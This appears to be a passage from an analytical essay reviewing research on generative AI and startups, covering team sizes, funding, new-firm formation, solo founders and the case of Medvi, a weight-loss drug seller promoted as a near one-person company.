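A 12% rise in tasks seems too small to explain a 90% rise in revenue. Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, which partly explains the difference.

Suppose each group has 100 startups. In the standard-advice group, 50 earn nothing, 45 earn $1,000 each and five earn $40,000 each, for a total of $245,000. If the workshops raise the top five to $84,000 each and change nothing for the other 95, the total becomes $465,000, or 1.9 times as much, although the typical startup earns no more than before. The real pattern was less extreme. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the workshops helped startups at all levels, and that those in the case-study group were 4.7 percentage points more likely to launch a product. Even so, a typical founder shouldn't expect a workshop to double revenue.

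It is less clear whether more startups in the case-study group earned any revenue. *The Mapping Problem*, by thinkingaides, cites a chart in the paper in which 48.1% of the standard-advice group and 46.6% of the case-study group had some revenue. If the chart describes the end of the programme, the whole gain in revenue came from startups earning larger sums. That would be hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap in paying customers, so the chart may describe an earlier week.

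Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plans for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* when the programme began. Their primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the startup was still operating six months later, and revenue was a secondary outcome. The result for AI uses is therefore the most reliable in the table. Ten weeks is also a short period over which to measure revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 in that time with four customers, so losing one could have cut its revenue by a quarter or more.

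Venture investors would still value a method that helps only the top tenth, since they rely on a few large successes.

### Wanting less money

Kim and colleagues based the 39.5% fall in demand for capital on founders' expectations about investment, and measured demand for labour from the skills founders expected to recruit. They did not measure money raised or people hired. The case-study group had also just heard how Ranger put off raising money, so some founders may have been repeating the lesson. The amounts startups actually raised went up, mostly among the most successful.

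Still, $220,000 is a large difference for a team of four. At $150,000 a year, it would cover an engineer's cost for nearly a year and a half. The founders did not plan to hire fewer people, so they seem to have expected the same team to get further before it needed investors.

Nobody measured the quality of the extra work. thinkingaides points to a startup that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans. A mistake in those plans could cost far more than the agent saved, and it would probably surface long after the ten weeks ended.

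### Staff cuts where AI could do more of the work

The founders in the experiment had signed up to learn about AI. Gupta and colleagues studied a much broader group. They followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 until August 2025. The startups had 11 employees on average. Their staff records came from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from LinkedIn profiles.

The economists couldn't see which startups used AI, so they estimated each one's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could do. They averaged existing estimates for each occupation over the people each startup employed just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If six of ten employees have jobs with 50% exposure and four have jobs with 20%, the startup's exposure is 38%. They then compared how more and less exposed startups changed after ChatGPT came out, allowing for trends in each industry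 and state.

| Outcome | Average before ChatGPT | Change at 100% exposure | Change at 41% exposure (the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.1 | −7.5% | −3.1% |
| Code contributions on GitHub, per quarter | 219 | +64%* | +22%* |
| Chance of being in the top fifth by sales | 17.7% | +4.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Chance of a venture round in a given quarter | 7.9% | +1.7 points | +0.7 points |
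| Chance of a late-stage round in a given quarter | 0.55% | +0.33 points | +0.13 points |
| Total money raised | $2.2 million | +50%* | +18%* |

An asterisk marks results that are only weakly significant, which means that chance could produce them up to one time in ten.

The headline cut in staff of about 8% applies to a startup with 100% exposure, meaning AI could do all of its tasks. Only about one in ten startups had an exposure above 50%. Gupta and colleagues' text gives the average exposure as 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.4%, while their summary table gives 39%, which implies 3%. At either average, a startup with 11 employees lost about a third of one employee or less. Most of the sample had between 25% and 50% exposure, and a startup at 50% shrank only about 2% more than one at 25%.

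Headcount at the startups fell because more people left, while hiring hardly changed. The startups lost mainly junior staff and people doing hands-on work, many of whom took lower-paid jobs. Departing employees were no more likely than before to start their own companies.

At full exposure, startups led by someone with a computer science degree shrank by about 19%, while other startups shrank by 5%. In the accelerator experiment, technical founders gained no more than others, perhaps because everyone there got technical training. Together, these results suggest that programming skill helps founders who have to work out for themselves how to use AI, and that some of that skill can be taught in a few weeks.

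Exposure to AI is only a rough guide to its use. To check it, the economists looked at job adverts and found that exposed startups began to mention AI tools more often. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measured use directly, from 21,559 firms' payments to AI suppliers, and got a different result. The firms that spent the most on AI per employee increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after they adopted it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no clear change.

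Firms may have spent more on AI because they were growing, so Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that adopted later. But the heavy spenders' headcount had already diverged from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months checked before adoption. The sample also includes many established companies, and "heavy" spending averaged $34 per employee a month, far less than a team running coding agents all day would pay. Both studies could be right if AI lets most startups do the same work with slightly fewer people, while those that invest most in it also find new work to do.

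### Fewer people and more money

In Gupta and colleagues' data, startups with more exposure raised more money, whereas founders in the experiment wanted less. The amount a startup can raise differs from the amount its founders want because it depends on investors, who were paying more for anything connected with AI. The economists' result for staff held when they dropped startups that had moved into AI products. The same test matters more for funding, because an exposed startup that added an AI product could attract money for that reason alone.

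The evidence on output is mixed. The rise in code contributions was measured only for the fifth of startups that the economists could match to GitHub, and a rise in code often leads to a much smaller rise in finished software. The sales result is more useful, but it shows only that exposed startups were more likely to reach the top fifth, not how much their sales grew. Gupta and colleagues call each measure "individually noisy".

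Gupta and colleagues also compared venture firms that had mostly backed startups in exposed industries with those that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, the average first investment by firms that had mostly backed exposed industries fell by about 12%, or $0.9 million from $7.9 million, and they made about 7% more first investments. The typical firm in the data makes very few first investments, so the rise amounts to roughly three extra deals a year for every hundred firms. The total these firms invested barely changed.

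Ewens and colleagues found that investors had made the same shift after Amazon launched its cloud. Gupta and colleagues argue that startups have fared differently with AI. The cloud cut only the cost of starting a company, and more funded startups went on to fail. AI cuts labour costs for as long as a company operates, and startups exposed to AI became more likely to reach a late-stage round.

This contrast is weaker than it looks because it compares different kinds of startup. The rise in failures came among startups first funded after 2006, whereas the startups that did well in Gupta and colleagues' data were founded before ChatGPT. The startups comparable to the cloud-era failures got the smaller first investments from 2023 onwards and are still too young to judge. Raising a late-stage round also shows that investors are optimistic, not that the company has succeeded.

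Total employment at startups fell by an estimated 0.6%, well within the margin of error. Existing startups shrank where exposure to AI was high, but new ones became more common and hired almost as many people as the existing ones lost. Elena Simintzi, one of the economists, describes the result as "not more jobs, but more firms" in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*.

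### Companies built around AI

The startups that Gupta and colleagues followed already existed when ChatGPT was released and had to change how they worked. An AI-native company can plan for a small team from the beginning. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared such companies with other startups from the same industry and period.

Kim and Koning's main sample is 2,891 companies that went through Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, of which 990 labelled themselves AI startups. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the AI startups had about 13 employees on average and the others had 42. That is a gap of 69%, but AI startups tend to be younger and to work in different industries. The gap fell to 25% when Kim and Koning compared only companies in the same industry and Y Combinator intake.

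The gap was 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed companies from PitchBook. For that sample, Kim and Koning had to train a program to guess which companies were AI startups from their descriptions. The program put some AI startups in the wrong group, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. But Y Combinator companies are unusual, so their 25% gap may be too high an estimate for startups in general.

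The AI startups had smaller teams with a different mix of staff. Engineers made up a 13% larger share, while managers and entry-level workers each made up a share about 15% smaller. Investors valued the AI startups about as highly as the others, so a company with 25% fewer people was worth about a third more per employee. The two groups also raised similar amounts of money.

Kim and Koning examined whether AI startups had smaller teams because they used AI tools or because they built AI into their products. AI startups' job adverts were 2.6 times as likely to mention tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, but companies that mentioned them did not have smaller teams once the researchers allowed for other differences. Companies that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than similar companies. The gap was widest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI startups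 had about 70% fewer staff than others. Buteau gives the example of Gamma in *The rise of the AI native firm*. Gamma's customers make their presentations with its software, so about 30 employees can serve millions of them, whereas a design agency needs more designers for every new client.

Model fees offset some of this saving. Suppose an ordinary startup has 20 employees at $150,000 each and an AI-native rival has 15. The rival saves $750,000 a year in wages. If its gross margin is 53% instead of 80%, it pays 27 cents more to serve each dollar of sales. Once it sells more than about $2.8 million a year, that extra cost exceeds the saving in wages. This threshold would be higher if the rival had a better margin or even fewer employees.

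Kim and Koning stress that their findings are correlations. Founders choose whether to build an AI company, and those who do differ in other ways that affect team size. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that staff at these startups are more often senior, from elite universities and based in Silicon Valley. Senior engineers there are expensive, so a company that hires them might keep its team small whatever it sold. Some founders who prefer small teams may also be drawn to AI.

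The valuations are even harder to interpret. Investors were paying a premium for AI startups, so a high value per employee partly reflects investor enthusiasm. If AI valuations fell by a quarter, the advantage per employee in the Y Combinator sample would disappear, even if the companies worked exactly as before. Some of the 990 startups may also have adopted the AI label to attract investors, although that would make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap in team size.

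### The end of cheap money

Teams have also become smaller at startups in general. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* gives these figures for its customers.

| Stage | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, average employees | 53 | 45 | −15% |
| Series D, average employees | about 185 | 131 | −29% |

The median company at the seed stage had four employees, though Walker (2026) gives five in *State of Startup Compensation Highlights From 1M Employees*. The median salary for staff who don't manage others rose by 6.4% in two years, and their initial share grants grew by nearly 11%. A 15% cut in staff with a 6.4% rise in pay reduces the wage bill by about 10%. Peter Walker, who runs Carta's research, thinks AI-native startups save nothing overall, and writes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that they spend "as much or more than ever" as money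 moves from payroll to tokens.

The slowdown in hiring began before the launch of ChatGPT, although Carta links the two. In Carta's figures, net hiring (new hires minus departures) peaked at more than 55,000 people in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. Venture funding had just hit a record. Money then became more expensive as the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023.

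Higher interest rates hurt startups because most of their profits, if any, are years away. At a rate of 1%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 today, and at 5% it is worth $61. Investors could also earn a decent return from government bonds with almost no risk. Startups that had hired expecting to raise another round soon had to make their cash last, and the quickest way was to cut staff. Layoffs at Carta's customers peaked in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and very few companies could have reorganised around it.

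Gupta and colleagues' results are harder to explain by rising interest rates. Startups more and less exposed to AI grew at similar rates until ChatGPT came out, even though interest rates had been rising for eight months. The result also held when the economists left out every startup with venture funding, which higher rates should have hurt most. But the gap opened within the first quarter after the launch, suspiciously soon for founders to have learned what the tool could do. Some of that early drop may have come from layoffs that companies had already planned, if these fell mostly on the kinds of junior work that also count as exposed to AI. The gap kept growing until 2025, which fits a gradual spread of AI better than a single round of cuts.

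Average team size at each funding stage can also change because different companies reach that stage. If AI startups now raise their Series B when they are younger, the average team at that stage will be smaller even if no company has cut staff.

Interest rates explain the fall in hiring in 2022 and 2023 well, but they explain hiring since then less well. Early-stage valuations on Carta reached record levels in 2026, yet its customers hired about 26,000 people that January, the fewest in any January since 2018 and 65% below the 2022 peak. The January figure will probably rise a little because companies log some hires late. Startups that could raise money on good terms were no longer spending it on staff as they had in 2021. AI is the most likely reason, although investors who had watched companies overhire and then lay people off may also have pressed founders to keep their teams small.

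## New companies and solo founders since ChatGPT

If AI lets a smaller team launch a product, more people should be starting companies, including many who never approach investors. Economists have looked for this increase by ranking industries or places according to how much AI can help their workers, then comparing the number of companies started in each before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

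### New firms in American industries

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) used a commercial business directory to count new American firms in each industry from 2020 to 2024. They ranked the industries using Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. They matched these requests to about 19,000 work tasks, averaged the tasks into occupations, and averaged the occupations into industries, weighted by how many people do each job there. Software ranked near the top, healthcare in the middle, and delivery and mining near the bottom.

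After 2022, the number of new firms grew about 20% more in industries with above-median exposure to AI than in those with below-median exposure. For example, if both groups had started with 1,000 new firms a year and the less exposed group had grown to 1,050, the more exposed group would have reached about 1,260.

AI can lead people to start companies by making them cheaper to launch or by giving founders something new to sell, and the 20% includes both effects. Among startups founded in 2023 or later that the three economists could classify, 43% sold a product that depended on AI. A company that sells AI-generated video could not have existed in 2019 no matter how much its founders spent, so its founding does not show that launching got cheaper. Nearly all the AI-native startups rented their models, and only about 5% depended little on outside suppliers.

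All the growth in the number of new firms came from those that started with fewer employees than was typical for their industry, and the number of larger entrants didn't change. Among startups listed on Crunchbase, those in exposed fields had about 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, or roughly one person fewer than the average of 4.6.

If there were 20% more new firms and each had 25% fewer people, new firms would employ 10% fewer people in total. But Bena and colleagues also found that employment at firms less than two years old rose 7.4% more in exposed industries. With 20% more firms, that increase implies that the average new firm shrank by about 10%, much less than the Crunchbase startups, most of which are IT companies.

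Using other employment data, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that, up to the first quarter of 2026, newly opened workplaces created no more jobs in industries exposed to AI than in others. Their data count a new branch of an existing company as an opening, which could hide a change among startups.

New firms in exposed industries also appeared in more states and counties. The increase was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where most venture capital is invested. It was also larger in counties with few specialists in the industry. One would expect this if AI replaced colleagues and money that founders in those places couldn't find, but remote work could have produced much the same pattern.

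The estimate is far smaller in official data. Bena and colleagues found that business applications to the US government rose 3.8% more in exposed sectors, or 5.5% more for corporations. These data divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, so each exposed sector includes many firms that AI helps very little. If AI raised the number of new firms by 20% in a fifth of a sector and had no effect in the rest, the total for the sector would rise by 4%. That could explain the gap, but small online firms may also now be added to the commercial directory sooner than before.

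The ranking comes from conversations in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so a boom in software startups could have made software look more exposed. This probably didn't affect the results much, because older measures and one based on Microsoft's Copilot rank industries in a similar order. Bena and colleagues also checked whether the exposed industries were simply recovering from the pandemic. They allowed industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021 to follow their own trends, and the results hardly changed.

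A 2026 paper by Marchesi and Tang, which Esposito and Zhang summarise, comes closer to measuring the cost of trying an idea. Marchesi and Tang scored industries by how much AI can help with starting a firm, as opposed to the industry's ordinary work. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10% in the industries where AI could help most. The rise was concentrated where founders have to experiment, as the venture capital model of cheaper trials would predict.

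The new firms were also more likely to survive and grow. This fits Gupta and colleagues' argument that AI, unlike the cloud, keeps saving a company money after launch, but it may also be because founders who were quick to use ChatGPT were unusually capable.

### Small firms in China

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses China's company register, which recorded more than 12 million new firms from 2021 to 2024. The study divides the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres and compares "high-AI" hexagons with others in the same city. A hexagon counts as high-AI if someone there filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019, assuming that people who already understood AI would be quicker to use the new tools.

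After ChatGPT's release, each high-AI hexagon gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. This was probably much less than a doubling, even though *AI as Cofounder*, the slides for the same research, gives an average of 4.82 new firms per hexagon. Places with AI patents tend to be busy business districts, and probably had far more new firms than average to begin with. Nationwide, the extra firms came to about 51,000 a quarter, or 6% of all new firms, and were in only about 10,000 hexagons.

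All of the increase came from small firms, with less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital, while the number of larger new firms fell. New firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and fewer of their founders had started another company in the previous three years. Lu and colleagues found the opposite for the AI of the 2010s, which helped large firms most.

These results are harder to interpret because China abandoned its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. Retail and business services, which were among the sectors with the most growth in new firms, would have recovered then anyway. To test whether innovative districts had just recovered faster, Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI. The effect largely vanished, which is good evidence against that explanation.

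The other change affects the split between small and large firms. Under a company law that took effect in July 2024, shareholders must pay in the capital they register within five years, so founders have a reason to register less. A firm that would once have registered 2 million yuan might now register 500,000, and would be counted as small instead of large even though its business was the same. This shift can't explain the rise in the total number of firms or why founding teams got smaller.

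### Half a million applications a month

The US has no national company register like China's. The closest substitute is the number of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that a business needs to hire employees or to form a partnership or corporation, and often to open a business bank account. Restaurant owners and freelance consultants fill in the same form, so the total isn't limited to software companies.

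Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. It was the seventh month in a row above half a million (Duprey 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimated that Americans start about that many businesses in a whole year. Applications are so much more numerous because most lead to a one-person business or to nothing. The Census Bureau expects only 27,867 of October's applicants, fewer than 6%, to have employees within a year.

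The bureau also marks applications that look likely to lead to hiring, based on the industry and whether the applicant plans to pay wages. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), in *The age of the solopreneur*, a post for Stripe, found that total applications began to climb again in late 2024, while applications from likely employers stayed roughly level. Nearly all the growth was in businesses that didn't expect to hire.

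Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, compared this growth across sectors in her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026). She counted likely solo businesses by subtracting likely employers from all applications, then compared four sectors where many firms use AI (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with construction and wholesale trade.

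| Change | Exposed to AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from likely solo businesses, early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Self-employed people without staff, by occupation, 2022–2023 to 2025 | +20% | about 0% |

The second row comes from a household survey and compares the ten occupations most exposed to AI with the ten least exposed, such as roofers. Management analysts, many of whom are consultants, are in the most exposed group. The share who work for themselves without staff rose from 5.6% to 7.0% by early 2026, while total employment in the occupation kept growing.

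The two groups of sectors moved roughly together from 2015 until 2023, which makes the later gap more convincing. But construction and wholesale trade are an odd comparison for consulting. High mortgage rates hurt builders and tariffs hurt wholesalers, so the comparison group may have had a bad two years for reasons unrelated to AI. That could exaggerate the gap, but it can't explain why applications in the exposed sectors grew by more than a quarter.

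Palagashvili found that applications from likely employers fell 6.4% in the exposed sectors over the same two years, which ended in early 2026. Bena and colleagues found that these applications rose 3.8% more in exposed sectors than elsewhere, over a period that ended in April 2025. The findings need not conflict, because they cover different periods and only the second compares exposed sectors with others. Still, the recent applications offer little evidence that AI will produce a wave of new employers.

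Applications don't show how many solo businesses actually exist. The Census Bureau counts nonemployer businesses, which have no paid employees, every year, but it publishes the count late. According to the bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), the number rose 4.9% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2022. Esposito and Zhang report growth of 2.1% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, when the count rose by 1.56 million. Solo businesses therefore grew almost as fast in the two years before ChatGPT was widely used as they did in 2024, and more slowly in its first full year. The rise in 2024 is consistent with AI tools having become good enough to matter by then, but the growth in 2021 and 2022 shows that solo businesses can multiply without them.

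### Fraud, layoffs and a change of method

Some of the new applications could be fake. In 2020 the US government offered businesses emergency loans through the Paycheck Protection Program, which required a tax number and little else, and applications from likely solo businesses jumped. The programme stopped taking applications in May 2021. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that no comparable subsidy has existed since, and that new business registrations also rose in other countries. They were up about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France since 2017. (In 2018 France doubled the amount that people could earn under its simplified scheme for the self-employed, which probably accounts for some of the French growth.)

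Their other argument is that the share of businesses reaching $1 million in revenue within a year of joining Stripe was about 30% higher for those that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023. If many of the new businesses were inactive, that share should have fallen. But someone who registers a fake company to get a loan has no reason to take card payments, so such companies would mostly be missing from Stripe's data. The lack of a subsidy to steal is the better reason to doubt that fraud explains much of the growth.

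Until 2022, the Census Bureau's annual count of nonemployers excluded businesses with revenue above certain limits. The Bureau assumed that these businesses must have employees and reclassified them as employers, even if the owner had declared none. In 2022 it raised the limits, and the number of high-earning solo businesses in its statistics rose sharply, so comparing their numbers in 2021 and 2023 is nearly useless. The change didn't affect monthly business applications, which people file before they have any revenue, so it can't explain the growth in applications since 2024.

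It also can't explain Stripe's figures on high earners. The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise* reports that the number of solo businesses earning more than $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stripe. However, Stripe says it can't tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so it must have identified the solo ones some other way.

Layoffs are harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who loses a marketing job and takes on freelance clients may file a business application, and so may a graduate who can't find a first job. Bena and colleagues tested this explanation using the LinkedIn profiles of startup founders. After 2022, founders in AI-exposed industries were more likely than before to come from fast-growing companies, but no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to take a pay cut.

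But the economists found profiles for the founders of only about a third of the Crunchbase startups, and their data end in 2024. Founders on Crunchbase are also quite different from freelancers who have just lost a job. *Behind the Boom in Solopreneurship*, a survey by the payroll company Gusto, covers ordinary solo owners. In it, 54% of new owners named being their own boss as a main reason for starting and 53% named a flexible schedule, though people may prefer to give those reasons even if they had few other choices. Nearly half had started with less than $5,000.

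AI could also be behind the layoffs. If companies hire fewer junior analysts because AI does their work, and some of those analysts become freelancers, AI has led to new businesses without making them cheaper to start. Palagashvili says that household surveys can't distinguish people who chose to work for themselves from people who had to. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), she said she suspected that some young people had turned to solo work after failing to find jobs, but she had not yet tested this.

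Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, raised remote work as another explanation. In many of the sectors that use AI heavily, people also began working from home in 2020, and a company used to working with its own staff online can easily work with a freelancer the same way. Remote work fits the earlier boom better than the growth since 2024, because it had stopped spreading by then. Palagashvili agreed that it had probably made the later growth easier. She said her data are consistent with AI contributing to the rise but can't establish that it was the main cause.

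### What solo founders earn

A solo founder is someone who starts a company without co-founders, even if they hire people later. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that solo founders started 63% of the C corporations, the type of company venture investors usually require, formed through Stripe Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. Atlas is cheap and quick, so it probably attracts more people with untested ideas than other ways of incorporating do.

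Median revenue for solo-founded companies in their first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue in the top tenth was 19% higher. In 2025 founders in the top tenth earned about 61 times as much as the median founder, compared with 34 times in 2022. The two percentage changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025.

Median revenue can fall even if no founder earns less. Suppose 100 founders have revenues spread evenly from $100 to $10,000, so the median is $5,050. If 23 more people launch products that earn nothing, the median drops to $3,900, which is also a 23% fall. Easier launches would have this effect by bringing in people who are only trying something out. More competition among similar products would also lower the median, and the Atlas data can't separate the two effects.

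Extra beginners can't explain the gains in the top tenth, because adding companies with no revenue lowers that group's average. The strongest solo founders earned more in 2025, and better AI tools are a likely reason. Among companies that started in 2022 and 2023, Carey found that founders in the top tenth were about twice as likely as typical ones to sell a product that depends on AI. They also sold in ten countries in their first month, compared with three for typical founders, and kept nearly 30% of their customers into the second month, compared with 8%.

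After two years, solo startups with AI products had almost twice the revenue of other solo startups, but the difference in profit would be smaller. At the average margins in ICONIQ's survey, a startup with $200,000 in revenue from an AI product would have $106,000 left after paying to serve its customers, while one with $100,000 from ordinary software would have $80,000. The AI startup would therefore have about a third more to cover its other expenses.

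After two years, the median solo founder who sold to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median founder who sold to consumers. But founders choose their markets, and those with experience in an industry are probably more likely to sell to it, so copying the habits of the top tenth would not necessarily produce the same results.

### Teams at the top

Product Hunt is a website where people announce new digital products and other users vote on them. It lists each product's makers, so researchers can see who launched alone even when no company exists yet. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) analysed 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025 in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and were approaching twice their 2022 level by 2025.

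Solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches between 2022 and 2025. The growth was strongest in categories that teams used to dominate, such as business software and finance, which suggests that AI replaced some of a co-founder's work. But teams used AI too, so the comparison shows which group gained more from it, not how many launches AI caused.

The 90% figure also looks high next to another result in the study. If two-thirds of launches in 2022 had been solo, growth of that size would have raised the solo share to almost 80% by 2025. Yet teams' share of all launches was only two points lower after ChatGPT than before. The two-point drop compares averages over several years before and after ChatGPT, while the 90% compares 2025 with 2022 alone, which may have been an unusual year. The shift towards solo makers is probably real but smaller than 90% suggests.

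The share of solo products with no follow-up on Product Hunt within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%, so the share with one fell from 4.9% to 3%. If solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with a follow-up would still rise, from 49 to 60. The measure also misses makers who improve a product without announcing it on Product Hunt, so a missing follow-up doesn't prove that the maker gave up.

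Teams slightly extended their lead in the site's daily rankings. Their share of the top ten products rose from 50% to 53%, with the largest gains among teams of five or more, while the shares of solo makers and pairs fell. Kim, Kang and Song treat the rankings as a sign of quality and argue that AI can't yet replace the varied experience of several founders. But the rankings depend on votes and comments in the first day. Larger teams can ask more friends to vote, so the three-point change could reflect better publicity as easily as better products.

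Teams also do better on revenue, which is a fairer test. In Carey's data, solo startups earned more at first, but after two years the top tenth of startups with several founders had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo startups. The gap remained after accounting for money from investors, but it was only 5% among the top 1% of companies that had raised no outside money.

All of these companies started in 2022 or 2023, so their first two years were mostly over before coding agents became widely useful. Solo founders starting now have much better tools, and the gap may be smaller for companies founded in 2025. The 53% gap is also in total revenue rather than revenue per founder. If a solo founder earns $100,000 and a pair earns $153,000, the pair earns $76,500 each.

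Among new US startups on Carta, the share with a solo founder rose 13 points, from just under a quarter in 2019 to just over a third in 2025. Some of that rise came before ChatGPT. Walker (2025), in *Solo Founders Report 2025*, attributes the rise partly to technology that makes companies cheaper to create. Investors still back teams more often. In 2024, solo founders had started about a third of new companies on Carta but only about a sixth of those that raised venture capital.

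Investors don't necessarily turn solo founders down twice as often. Companies that raised money in 2024 were mostly founded in earlier years, when fewer people started alone, and a solo founder with low costs may never ask for investment. But the solo share of new companies was already close to a quarter in 2019, so company age explains only part of the difference.

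## How large a business a very small team can run

Most businesses without employees stay small. The US had about 30.4 million of them in 2023, with total revenue of $1.75 trillion, according to census figures used in *Not So Solo* (Bowen, 2026). That is an average of about $58,000 each. The heads of the two best-known AI companies nevertheless expect a single founder to build a company worth a billion dollars.

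### The billion-dollar forecast

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and some friends who run technology companies had a betting pool on the year of the first "one-person billion-dollar company". Confino (2024) reported the remark in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* and took it to mean a company that investors value at $1 billion and that has never hired anyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was asked at a company event in May 2025 when this would happen and answered "2026", according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says…* (2025).

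With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the best-known candidates for a one-person billion-dollar company fall short. In April the New York Times profiled Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs with two staff and a projected $1.8 billion of sales this year. Altman told the paper that he appeared to have won his bet. But the article, as quoted in Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* (2026), acknowledged that Medvi was "technically not" a one-person billion-dollar company, because its founder had hired his brother and some contractors. Medvi also had no valuation, because it had never raised money from investors.

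The $1.8 billion was a forecast of annual revenue, the amount customers pay in a year. Profit is what remains after all costs, and valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, mostly because of the profits they expect later. Startups also quote a run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. These figures can differ widely.

| Company | People | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit | Valuation |
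|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of Fish (dating site), 2008 | 1 | not published | $10 million | none until its sale in 2015 |
| Instagram, 2012 | 13 | none | none | $1 billion (sale price) |
| Medvi, 2025 | 1, then 2 | $401 million | about $65 million | none |
| Polsia (AI service for founders), 2026 | 1 | run rate above $10 million | not published | $250 million |

Polsia's investors valued it at 25 times its run rate. At that multiple, a software company could be worth $1 billion on $40 million of revenue. Medvi has ten times that revenue but pays most of it to other companies. At 15 times its 2025 profit, it would be worth just under $1 billion, though a buyer would probably want a large discount for its legal problems.

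Years before AI agents existed, the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million. Users filled the site with their own profiles, so it needed little new work as it grew. Confino notes that its founder, Markus Frind, nevertheless had about 75 employees by the time he sold it for $575 million.

### What Medvi bought from others

Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi from his house in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000. It sells compounded GLP-1 drugs, which are versions of drugs like Ozempic and Wegovy that pharmacies mix themselves and regulators have not approved. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026) reports that Gallagher used AI to write the software and website, make the adverts and answer customers. By the end of 2025, Medvi had 250,000 customers and a net profit margin of 16.2%. The Times checked the revenue and profit against Medvi's own accounts.

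That margin leaves about $336 million of costs, nearly all of which must have gone to outside suppliers, since Gallagher had no employees for most of the year. Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) also lists contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Hims & Hers, an older rival, had $2.4 billion of revenue and 2,442 employees, or about $983,000 per employee. At that ratio, Medvi would need about 400 employees for its sales. AI may have done some of their work, but the suppliers' staff did much of it.

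Outsiders also found many of the customers, through affiliates, marketers who earn a fee for each buyer they send. Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, examined the court papers of one affiliate, a Canadian firm called The Offer, which said it had brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars in revenues" a month. If that meant $20 million a month from January 2025 until the two fell out that August, it would be 40% of Medvi's sales for the year. The Offer was suing for about $1.06 million in unpaid invoices, so it had a reason to overstate its role. But Gallagher's guess that affiliates handled "maybe 30%" of the advertising is not far from that figure.

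In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Medvi that a Medvi website falsely implied that the company made its drugs itself and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. Gallagher says the letter was about an affiliate's site, medvi.io, and that his company never received one. But the FDA addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC, and Harrison Dupré found that Medvi's main site had shown the same misleading bottles in December 2025 (*AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, 2026).

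Buntz searched Facebook's public ad library in April and found more than 5,000 active Medvi ads, many from doctors who apparently didn't exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher admitted that Medvi's early website had shown before-and-after photos of other people with altered faces. The Times had mentioned those photos but left out the FDA letter and a class action over spam email. Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article* that the paper later added both, and that its editors wrote in a note that the article "should have included that information".

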